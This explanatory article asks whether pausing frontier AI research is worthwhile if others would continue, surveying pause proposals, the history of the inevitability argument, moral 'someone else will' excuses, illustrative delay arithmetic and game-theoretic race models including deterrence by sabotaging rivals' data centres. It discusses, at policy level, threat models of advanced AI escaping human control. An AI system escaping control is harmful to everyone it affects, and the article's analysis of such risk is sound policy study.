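# Should AI research be paused if it will continue anyway?

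## What a pause would be, and the case that it is pointless

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) research is a temporary stop to a defined part of the work, usually the training of models more capable than today's. Scientists, campaigners and public figures have proposed several forms of pause since 2023 because they fear that companies are building systems nobody will be able to control. A common objection, which does not dispute this fear, is that AI research will continue somewhere whatever anyone decides, so it is wiser to write rules and prepare for the risks than to try to stop the work.

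A prominent recent version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. These reasons do little to show that a pause is infeasible. The benefits and the prospects of safety are reasons not to want a pause, and they would have the same force even if governments could halt every laboratory. The point about authoritarian states depends on others continuing, but Amodei assumes this rather than arguing for it. The essay does argue for slowing down, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of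 training its latest model by at least six weeks.

### Kinds of pause

Developers train a model by running it through enormous quantities of data on specialised chips. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that training and everyday use require. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the models that qualify change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, defined alignment as the process of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. Most pause proposals stem from concern about long-run risk, the chance that advanced AI causes lasting, civilisation-wide harm, including a permanent loss of human control.

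Proposals differ in what they would stop, whom they would bind and when they would end. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Work on less powerful systems could continue, since the letter was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general". During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A week later, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people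 had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and noted that the letter did not explain how the pause would be verified. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 covers a smaller part of the field for a longer time. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. A prohibition without an end date is a ban, or moratorium, rather than a pause. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that the Institute reposted in March 2026, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, as calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium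 in the usual sense", but simply a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition of scientific agreement better than that of public support, since the public could refuse a system that every scientist thought safe.

The signatories are an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton, an AI pioneer. Hardin's list adds another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, as well as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The number of signatories is unclear because the Institute has published two very different totals: 71,390 on the Statement's site in July 2026, and 134,015 on its list of open letters in August.

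It is also unclear what the prohibition would stop in practice. The preamble to the Statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release lowers this to "most" tasks. Both definitions describe a finished system, but a regulator would have to rule on a training run before anyone knew what it would produce. The Statement is a single sentence and sets no limit on compute or capability that would settle the matter.

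The broadest proposals would restrict research itself. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a limit on large training runs would not hold for long if scientists kept finding more efficient methods. They point out that a single 2017 paper made it practical to train today's language models on specialised commercial chips. They warn that if another discovery let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, any measure against superintelligence would have to be far more onerous and would fail sooner. They therefore want to halt the search for better algorithms too, though they concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking.

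The proposals differ in who must stop. Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because, by his account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A national law would bind every developer in one country but none elsewhere. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted all key actors to pause. The objection that others will continue is strongest against a pause by one company. It would not apply to a halt that bound everyone, though such a halt may be impossible to obtain or verify. The end date matters too. People who ask for six months expect research to resume, whereas a ban until scientists agree that it is safe to continue could last a few years or forever.

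### Where the objection comes from

The objection that a pause would be pointless predates the proposals for one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that they might be impossible, because single neurons might do so much computing that hardware would never catch up. But if they were possible, he thought, governments "in deadly fear" of the outcome would not stop them. Advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

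Vinge offered thin support for this strong claim. He argued only from competition and named no technology that governments had tried and failed to forbid. The only prohibition he mentioned came from fiction. He also left room for human choice. He wrote that people start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

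Seven years later Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the other side in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem, because their products could copy themselves and because small groups with the right knowledge could make them without rare materials or large plants. He rejected escape into space and technical shields as solutions. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

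Unlike Vinge, Joy cited a precedent. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorists could then duplicate them easily. Joy acknowledged that the newer technologies would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Nuclear work in 1945 separated fairly well into civilian and military parts, and atomic tests left radioactivity that others could measure. The newer technologies were thoroughly commercial, so inspectors would have to work "on an unprecedented scale", which would compromise some trade secrets and privacy. Joy thought verification was a difficult "but not an unsolvable" problem. He listed what it would require (transparency, new protection for intellectual property, scientists willing to blow the whistle) but did not say how anyone would achieve it.

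The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, answered him that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but disputed Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards miniaturisation across countless separate projects, so there was no central effort to stop. Giving up whole fields, he wrote, would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments had been abandoned as a precaution, and it would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that tried. It would also drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

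Kurzweil is sometimes cited for the view that all restraint is futile, but in his reply to Joy he endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would refrain from building things that can replicate in a natural environment. He also wanted regulators and surveillance. He disagreed with Joy about how much of a technology people can give up, and the proposals of the 2020s differ widely in how much they would ban. A ban on all research into better algorithms is close to what he thought untenable, while a ban on one kind of system is closer to what he accepted, provided that someone can separate it from the rest of the field.

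A more abstract version is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). As worded in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, humanity will eventually obtain all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". A lasting worldwide ban would stop those efforts in at least one field, so the conjecture does not prove that such a ban would fail. It also sets no date for "eventually", so it would still hold if a capability arrived after fifty years of delay.

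Bostrom drew the same distinction in a shorter essay with the same title and year, where he asked people who doubt that a technology will come whether they doubt that it is possible at all or only that it will come soon. He also gave a historical reason to expect little from restraint by one country. When a country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere, and the others eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. He made an exception for a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, because it would have no outside competitor. In his account, then, restraint is less effective because there are many independent powers, and it would become more effective the more they could act together.

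The legal scholar John McGinnis applied the argument to AI policy in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He held that relinquishing or regulating harmful kinds of AI was infeasible, and that AI was so central to military power that holding it back "would empower the worst nations on earth". The first objection is to a restraint that everyone keeps, and the second is to one that only scrupulous countries keep, which must be feasible if it is to do any harm. McGinnis proposed that governments instead support "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not endanger humans. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* presents a later version of the case, with the further claim that malevolent AI is more likely to come from less free societies, where social norms expose researchers to less criticism.

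The objection has changed little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that most criticism of the 2025 Statement concerns feasibility. Critics argue that all states might be better off under a mutual moratorium, but that each has an incentive to break it. The paper quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral stop would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute. It presents the critics' view in order to dispute it, but does so fairly.

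### The argument in steps

With the history stripped away, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI research will continue whatever anyone decides.
2. A restraint that does not bind everyone achieves little, or does harm.
3. Planning can lower long-run risk while research goes on.

Therefore it is better to plan than to pause.

Each premise needs its own evidence. The first is a prediction, and how strong a claim it makes depends on who "anyone" includes. Vinge meant all the world's governments, acting out of fear. Supporting that version would require showing that states cannot agree to a halt or cannot verify one, and accounting for the technologies that people have held back. If "anyone" means a single company or country, the premise is much easier to believe, but it does not rule out a joint halt.

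The second premise depends on how much of the abandoned work others take up, how soon, and whether they are more dangerous than the developer who stopped. Kurzweil and McGinnis both assumed that the worst actors would take over the field. That may be true of terrorists working with pathogens but false of the company in second place in an AI race, so the premise has to be judged on facts about the particular rivals. Even a partial restraint might give people more time, and its value would then depend on how they used it.

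The conclusion also holds only if planning and pausing compete, which is doubtful. The 2023 signatories wanted six months to write safety protocols, and Anthropic delayed its training run to work on security and alignment.

The third premise tends to get the least scrutiny, although Vinge had already given a reason to doubt it. He considered building rules of conduct into a superhuman machine and concluded that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly inferior to unrestricted versions, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. Anyone who argues that competition would defeat a ban has to explain why it wouldn't also defeat the plans and safety rules meant to replace the ban, since those can also slow down whoever adopts them.

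## What follows if research would continue anyway

Even if AI research would continue somewhere after a pause, the pause would not necessarily be pointless. Someone who says "it will happen anyway" may mean that a pause changes nothing, that it only delays the outcome, that it hands the lead to others, or that it provokes a backlash and speeds up the work. These claims cannot all be true of the same pause, and evidence for one often does not support another.

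### Four claims in one phrase

In a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *There's no such thing as pausing AI research*, Andy Patel, a researcher at WithSecure Intelligence, argued that a pause changes nothing. Even if the entire world agreed to halt AI research by threat of force, he wrote, computers would eventually become powerful enough for ordinary people to create artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks) in their garages. He shared the worry that malicious people would build evil AI, but thought that pausing GPT-5 would not change the probability "in the slightest". His argument supports a much weaker conclusion. If people will eventually be able to build such systems at home, no pause can prevent it forever, but a pause could still change when it happens, who does it first and how well prepared everyone else is.

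In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) suspected that some people treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. They think that stalling AI gains no time unless it can last forever, and that a regulation is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. She acknowledged that her diagnosis might well be unfair, but it fits Patel's piece.

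Others accept that a pause would cause a delay but think the delay would be worth little. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as predicting that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought restraint by all the powerful actors would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Yudkowsky has since called for a ban that also covers research, while others start from the same premise and favor planning over a pause. The premise alone supports neither conclusion. A delay can still be worthwhile, as it is when medicine postpones death. Grace thought a year or two could matter a good deal, since safety work would continue and both public opinion and relations between states can change quickly.

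The blogger Scott Alexander worried that careful developers would lose their lead. As Grace summarises his argument, campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies. Reckless developers would then build powerful AI first, and their competence and values would decide the outcome. This could happen even with a long delay, since powerful AI might arrive three years later but come from worse developers.

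The claim about backlash is the least developed. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace also quotes, predicted that regulation to slow research would fail, because everyone likes science, jobs and cures, and that the attempt would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. That loss of goodwill could raise the risk without making advanced AI arrive any sooner. A pause would speed up the work only if rivals added more research than the paused party gave up, for instance because a government saw an opening and raised its spending. Grace replied to Byrnes that many AI researchers already take the danger seriously and don't want to destroy the world, so a call for caution need not make enemies of them.

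### How much delay would be left

Some arithmetic helps to separate these claims. Suppose that at its present pace the field will reach some dangerous capability in T months. One party (a company, a country or a group of them) supplies a share a of frontier progress, and then stops. Others take up a share r of the work it has dropped, which is the offset rate. The field then moves at 1 − a + ar of its old pace, so the time to the capability becomes

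T / (1 − a(1 − r)).

The numbers in the table are illustrative and are not estimates of anything. They take T as 24 months and a as 0.6.

| Offset rate r | Time to the capability if the party never resumes | Effect of a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 months | 3.6 months later |
| 0.5 | 34.3 months | 1.8 months later |
| 0.9 | 25.5 months | 0.4 months later |
| 1 | 24.0 months | none |
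| 1.2 | 21.4 months | 0.7 months earlier |

A pause leaves the date unchanged only if the offset rate is exactly 1, so anyone who says that a pause changes nothing has to show that others would replace all of the lost work. At a rate of 0.9, the delay is so short that people who call it worthless have a point. A backlash would have to push the rate above 1, which would bring the date forward.

The right-hand column is for a party that stops for P months and then resumes at its old pace, which causes a total delay of a(1 − r)P. If a party that supplies 60% of progress stops for six months and others make up half the loss, the total delay is less than two months. Anthropic's six-week pause would cause a shorter delay. If the company supplied a quarter of frontier progress (an invented share) and stopped all its research, an offset rate of 0.5 would leave a delay of about five days. But it put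 off only the first stage of training for one model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research continues inside the company and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

The offset rate depends on what happens to the staff, chips and customers of whoever stops. The rate will be high if the engineers leave for a competitor and a cloud provider rents the same chips to another laboratory, and lower if the company keeps both and puts them to work on safety. It could even fall below zero, because followers learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, the spread of methods and results from the leading developer. A rival like that would slow down when the leader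 stopped. The 81% comes from the scenario's assumptions, though, not from measurement.

Grace uses the history of penicillin to question whether someone will always take up valuable work. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The example is weaker evidence about frontier AI than about unexplored fields, because several rich companies already train frontier models, whereas no penicillin industry existed in 1930.

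The formula also assumes that all developers contribute to shared progress, which is reasonable when they publish their methods. If they keep their methods secret, the date depends on the fastest developer, and it might not change if the third-place developer left.

### When a pause changes who arrives first

Displacement is the shift of leading work from those who stop to those who do not, and it can outweigh a delay. Take another illustrative case. A careful developer has a 0.7 probability of reaching the dangerous capability first, and if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Everyone else carries a 30% chance. The total risk is

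0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%.

Now the careful developer pauses, and its probability of arriving first falls to 0.3:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%.

To get back to 16%, the time gained would have to cut both risks by a third, to about 6.7% and 20%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. The added risk is the probability that shifts from the careful developer to the others, multiplied by the difference between their risks. Here that is 0.4 × 20 percentage points, or 8 points. If the others were nearly as careful, with a risk of 12% instead of 30%, the pause would raise the total only from 10.6% to 11.4%, and a 7% cut in both risks would offset the increase. If the others stayed at 30% but a shorter pause lowered the careful developer's probability only from 0.7 to 0.6, the total would be 18%, and cutting both risks by one ninth would be enough.

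So the case for carrying on depends heavily on how much safer one developer is than another, and every developer has an interest in thinking itself the safe one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Grace doubted that the developer's character matters much, because if superhuman systems will not have acceptable values, the sentiments of the people who switch them on are a very small factor. On that view, the two risks in the example would both be high and close together, so displacement would add little risk.

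A pause can also do harm even if it doesn't change which developer arrives first. Carl Shulman made this argument in a comment on Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), an essay against treating AGI as inevitable. He wrote that a slowdown by the United States alone would tighten the race, leaving less slack for alignment and less ability to pause later, when it counts. In the example, if the careful developer kept its 0.7 chance of arriving first but the tighter race doubled its own risk to 20%, the total risk would be 23%, almost as high as if it had lost the lead.

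Safety research has the opposite effect when rivals can use it. Grace tested a model in which half of one side's safety work carries over to an opponent who does none. With her numbers, the best course was to give up all chance of winning and work on safety, because losing to an opponent who had some safety was better than winning with none. She called her models flawed in many ways and claimed only that the right speed is far from obvious.

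Anthropic, at least, treats displacement as a real drawback. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The newsletter also quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month ...". The argument from displacement also requires that the competitors be more dangerous, and neither remark shows that they were.

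### "If I don't, someone else will"

People also use this reasoning as a moral defense for taking part in work they think the world would be better without. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defense in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975; published in Polish in *Etyka*, Glover, 2003). In one of his main examples, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover pointed out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since there is always another candidate for the job. Yet he thought the argument was very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did.

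Glover first considered a weaker claim, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they ease their consciences by each taking one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has done anyone noticeable harm, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that each such harm counts as a fraction of the harm they add up to, which he called the principle of divisibility. It would apply to a programmer who says that one more programmer makes no difference. If 10,000 people (another invented number) contributed equally to frontier progress, a single resignation at an offset rate of 0.9 would still delay a capability due in 24 months by about ten minutes.

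Divisibility doesn't help when a substitute would do all of the work. Glover considered several replies to this harder case and rejected most of them. A common reply is to ask the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same. Following David Lyons, Glover objected that "the same" should include having an equally qualified substitute waiting, and if everyone in that situation did the same, things would be no worse. Leaving out such facts about others can lead to disaster. A state in a balance of terror might decide on this basis that it ought to disarm, do so alone, and be annihilated. A country that paused AI research alone for the same reason would take a similar risk.

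The argument from fairness did not persuade him either. A person who doesn't vote makes it no harder for others to vote, whereas someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), teaching notes on the paper, includes the reply that shirking may be unfair even when it burdens nobody.

Another reply is to refuse to take part, whatever the result. Glover named this after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel speech that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not with his help. Glover admired people who live this way, but he thought that someone who avoids doing wrong himself while others suffer as a result is too concerned with his own virtue. He also thought it is easy to confuse admiring a person with agreeing that the act was right.

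Glover thought the most promising reply was to count all the other effects of taking the weapons job. A scientist who refuses it can look for more useful research and campaign against the weapons work without seeming hypocritical. One who accepts while disapproving may slide into habitual deceit or self-disgust. A refusal may also contribute to what Glover called a spiral, in which each person's example influences the next, as in a run on a currency. He wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he admitted that such effects are sometimes too small to settle the matter, so an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no prospect of other work might be justified in taking the job.

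Philosophers who write about climate change have defended the excuse more broadly. Mark Budolfson argues, against Glover among others, that nobody is required to do what they know is both burdensome and futile. Christopher Freiman (2024) compares cycling to work for the sake of the climate with tossing coins into a well and wishing for a solution. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that this should trouble consequentialists because the results are bad when enough people act the same way, yet consequentialism seems to give no grounds for condemning any one of them.

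Whether the argument excuses work at an AI company depends on who offers it. A junior engineer in a crowded job market may be almost perfectly replaceable. A chief scientist probably isn't, and a company responsible for a large part of frontier progress certainly isn't. The excuse is therefore weakest for the people with the most power. Even when it holds, it shows only that refusing would do no good, and the world would still be better without the work. Executives tend to make the bolder claim that someone worse will do the work if they don't, which would make taking part a duty. This is the displacement argument again, and it needs evidence that the others are worse.

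When a group decides whether to pause, the excuse that someone else would do the research anyway works only if that someone is outside the group. Ten companies may each say truthfully that the other nine would carry on without them, but it doesn't follow that anyone would carry on if all ten stopped. A legislature debating a national pause is deciding for every laboratory in the country, so it is right to ask what would happen if they all stopped, as a lone scientist is not, provided that it counts foreign laboratories as possible substitutes. An agreement among all the states able to train frontier models would leave few substitutes beyond secret projects and newcomers.

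In the formula, widening the group raises a and normally lowers r. With a at 0.95 and r at 0.1, the 24 months become nearly fourteen years. Those values would not hold that long, because cheaper chips and better methods would keep bringing in newcomers. To that extent, Patel was right about the garages.

Grace complained that people who discuss slowing AI say "we" without thinking about which group they mean. She argued that if only the fear of China pressing ahead stops the United States from passing laws to reduce the risk, then China is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown, and it might be possible to tell the relevant people in China this.

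### Whether belief in inevitability makes itself true

Grace and Sharpe also dispute the premise that research must continue. Grace observed that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it, and listed valuable ones, from nuclear energy to geoengineering, that she guessed were advancing far more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. Restraint doesn't always need a treaty, either. People eat almost no sand, for example, because they know it would do them no good. If advanced AI would probably kill its own makers, she argued, good information might achieve much of what an agreement would. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's essay, also denied that each company gains by defecting, since a catastrophe would harm its own founders and investors. He thinks the companies continue because they disagree about facts, such as how sharply the risk rises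 with capability. If he is right, new evidence could change what they do.

Sharpe argues that past cases of restraint prove that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law", although he grants that the analogies with AI are imperfect. He thought a pause on all frontier AI was not feasible at the time and not quite warranted yet, but he wanted people to agree in advance on the warning signs that would justify a global pause.

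The belief that research will continue anyway could fulfil itself. A government that is sure its rival will go on sees no point in proposing a halt and speeds up instead, and the rival then draws the same conclusion. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in a comment on Sharpe's essay that people who treat a moratorium as unrealistic help to make it so. Amodei made a similar argument about despair in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". His company Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, as "not inevitable".

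A sceptic can accept all of this and answer that a forecast of what rivals will do may be correct whether or not the forecaster believes it. If Chinese laboratories would keep training frontier models no matter what Americans said about inevitability, then an American who predicts this is right. A belief can make itself true only by influencing people, and an American's pessimism may have no influence on plans in China.

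The sceptic still has to say whether rivals will continue if we do or will continue even if we stop, because their behaviour during a race is direct evidence only for the first. Larks, a pseudonymous commenter on Sharpe's essay, described three ways in which a pause by one country might not tighten the race. The other country might gain so large a lead that it had more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less pressure to hurry, and so pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to close anyway and thought most of the slowing would come early, when it would matter less.

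The displacement example gives a rough idea of how confident a country would need to be that others would follow its pause. Suppose total risk is 16% without a pause, 24% if one country pauses and nobody follows, and 8% if everyone follows. The pause then lowers expected risk only if the chance that the others follow is above one half. Critics of inevitability can show that rivals might follow, but on these numbers they would need to show that this is more likely than not.

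A country that offers to stop if the others do avoids most of this gamble, because it keeps its lead if they refuse. Shulman wanted campaigners to ask for this kind of agreement between states rather than a pause by the United States alone. He compared the choice with nuclear disarmament, where he strongly supports treaties to reduce arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons immediately. However, a conditional offer commits a country or company to little if it expects its rivals to refuse. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier one from Anthropic as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because it thought at least one rival would always refuse. That is also a forecast of what rivals would do, and nobody can test it without making them a serious offer.

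## Why companies and states expect each other to go on

A rival that refuses an offer to stop is not necessarily reckless. Two cautious governments that would both prefer a joint halt can still end up racing because of what each expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, distinguishes two situations in which this happens, and each calls for a different remedy.

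In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stopped. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Promising each other to stay silent doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

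In a coordination game, each party's best choice is to match the other. The stag hunt is the version that fits a pause. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, but a hunter who suspects that the other will go for a hare should do the same. Each needs good reason to believe that the other will keep an agreement to hunt the stag, but they don't need anyone to enforce it.

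### A race between two equal states

The example below simplifies the set-up in Roussel and colleagues' May 2026 preprint. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a loss is worth 0. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a catastrophe that harms each state by an amount C. A winner that paused causes no catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time, while a lone racer wins 90% of the time.

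A lone racer therefore wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The other payoffs follow the same way.

| What happens | Expected payoff to the state | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.63 | −0.59 | −3.29 |
| It pauses alone | 0.1 − 0.135C | −0.04 | −1.25 | −3.95 |
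| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −1.08 | −4.08 |

If the other state pauses, racing is better than pausing only when 0.765 − 0.135C is more than 0.5, which means C is below about 2. If the other state races, racing is better only when 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.1 − 0.135C, which means C is below about 22. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 2 and a stag hunt when C is between about 2 and 22. Above about 22, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

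The thresholds are far apart because a rival that races has already created most of the danger. If the rival pauses, a state that races raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 13.5%. If the rival races, the risk is already 13.5%, and joining in raises it only to 15% while raising the state's chance of winning from 10% to 50%. A government could therefore believe that a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as victory would be good, and still race because it thought the other side would.

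Pausing would not require much trust. With C at 3, a state should pause if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. With C at 10, a 14% chance is enough.

Roussel and colleagues derive the lone racer's chance of winning from how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence at all, rather than fixing it at 90%. For equal states, their formulas give a lone racer an 82% chance when this uncertainty is low, and thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the chance to 68% and the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gains a state less when superintelligence may be impossible to build. A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds. If uncertainty is low but a safe loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefits, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

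### When one state is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of this kind. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, developers could choose any level of safety, and competition pushed them to skimp on it. The danger grew when they knew too much about each other's progress. A developer that knows it is slightly behind can see that being a little less careful could put it in the lead, while one that doesn't know its position has less reason to take the risk. If so, some kinds of openness between rivals would do harm. Although it helps to know whether a rival has paused, it may not help to know how close that rival was to winning.

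Roussel and colleagues changed two things. They gave states only the two options of racing and pausing, and they let a catastrophe cost more than a victory is worth, which the earlier model had not. They found four cases:

- **Safe Harmony**: both states prefer to pause.
- **Preemption**: the only stable outcome is a race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- **Trust**: each state will pause if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.
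- **Subversion**: the leading state pauses and the one behind it races.

Subversion can occur only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, C is 2, and uncertainty is low. By the preprint's formulas, the leader does better to pause even if the follower races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning and avoids most of the danger. The follower does better to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% if the leader pauses. The follower would match a pause by the leader only if C were above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 between equals. So the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, even if both fear catastrophe equally.

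### Whether the prize is worth racing for

These calculations assume that whoever gets superintelligence first gains a great deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing on that assumption in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then give up part of it for safety if necessary, for example by doing extra alignment work at the critical moment. The lead would also let it negotiate an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously, and his argument shows why someone who fears a loss of control might still want to go faster now.

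In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that such a race is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one state lasting dominance, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it arrives. A race also increases the risk that nobody will be able to control the superintelligence. They concluded that rational states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. On this view, a bigger prize isn't enough to justify racing, because it also makes the race more dangerous.

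Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, applied a similar argument to Aschenbrenner's plan. They wrote that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and would then care enough about safety to use its lead for safety work. They doubted both assumptions, and also warned that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Their second doubt is more damaging, because a lead doesn't make the technology safer if nobody intends to use it for that purpose.

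Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already questioned, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. One reason for doubt is that spies might steal the winning system and soon erase the advantage. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. Sceptics add that brilliant designs still have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. If they are right, a state gains less by winning and loses less by coming second, and the thresholds fall. But this argument helps a pause only if leaders accept it, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledged that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Dung also co-wrote the Roussel preprint, so these papers are not independent.

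### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states use threats where they lack trust. They described a standoff that they called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which no state would seek sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking its data centres if not.

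In the example, the threat makes racing alone less attractive. If sabotage cut the lone racer's chance of winning from 90% to 60%, a state would gain by racing only if C were below about 0.1 when its rival pauses, or about 0.4 when its rival races. Almost any fear of catastrophe would then make both states pause. The calculation leaves out the harm from the sabotage itself, though, which might include a war.

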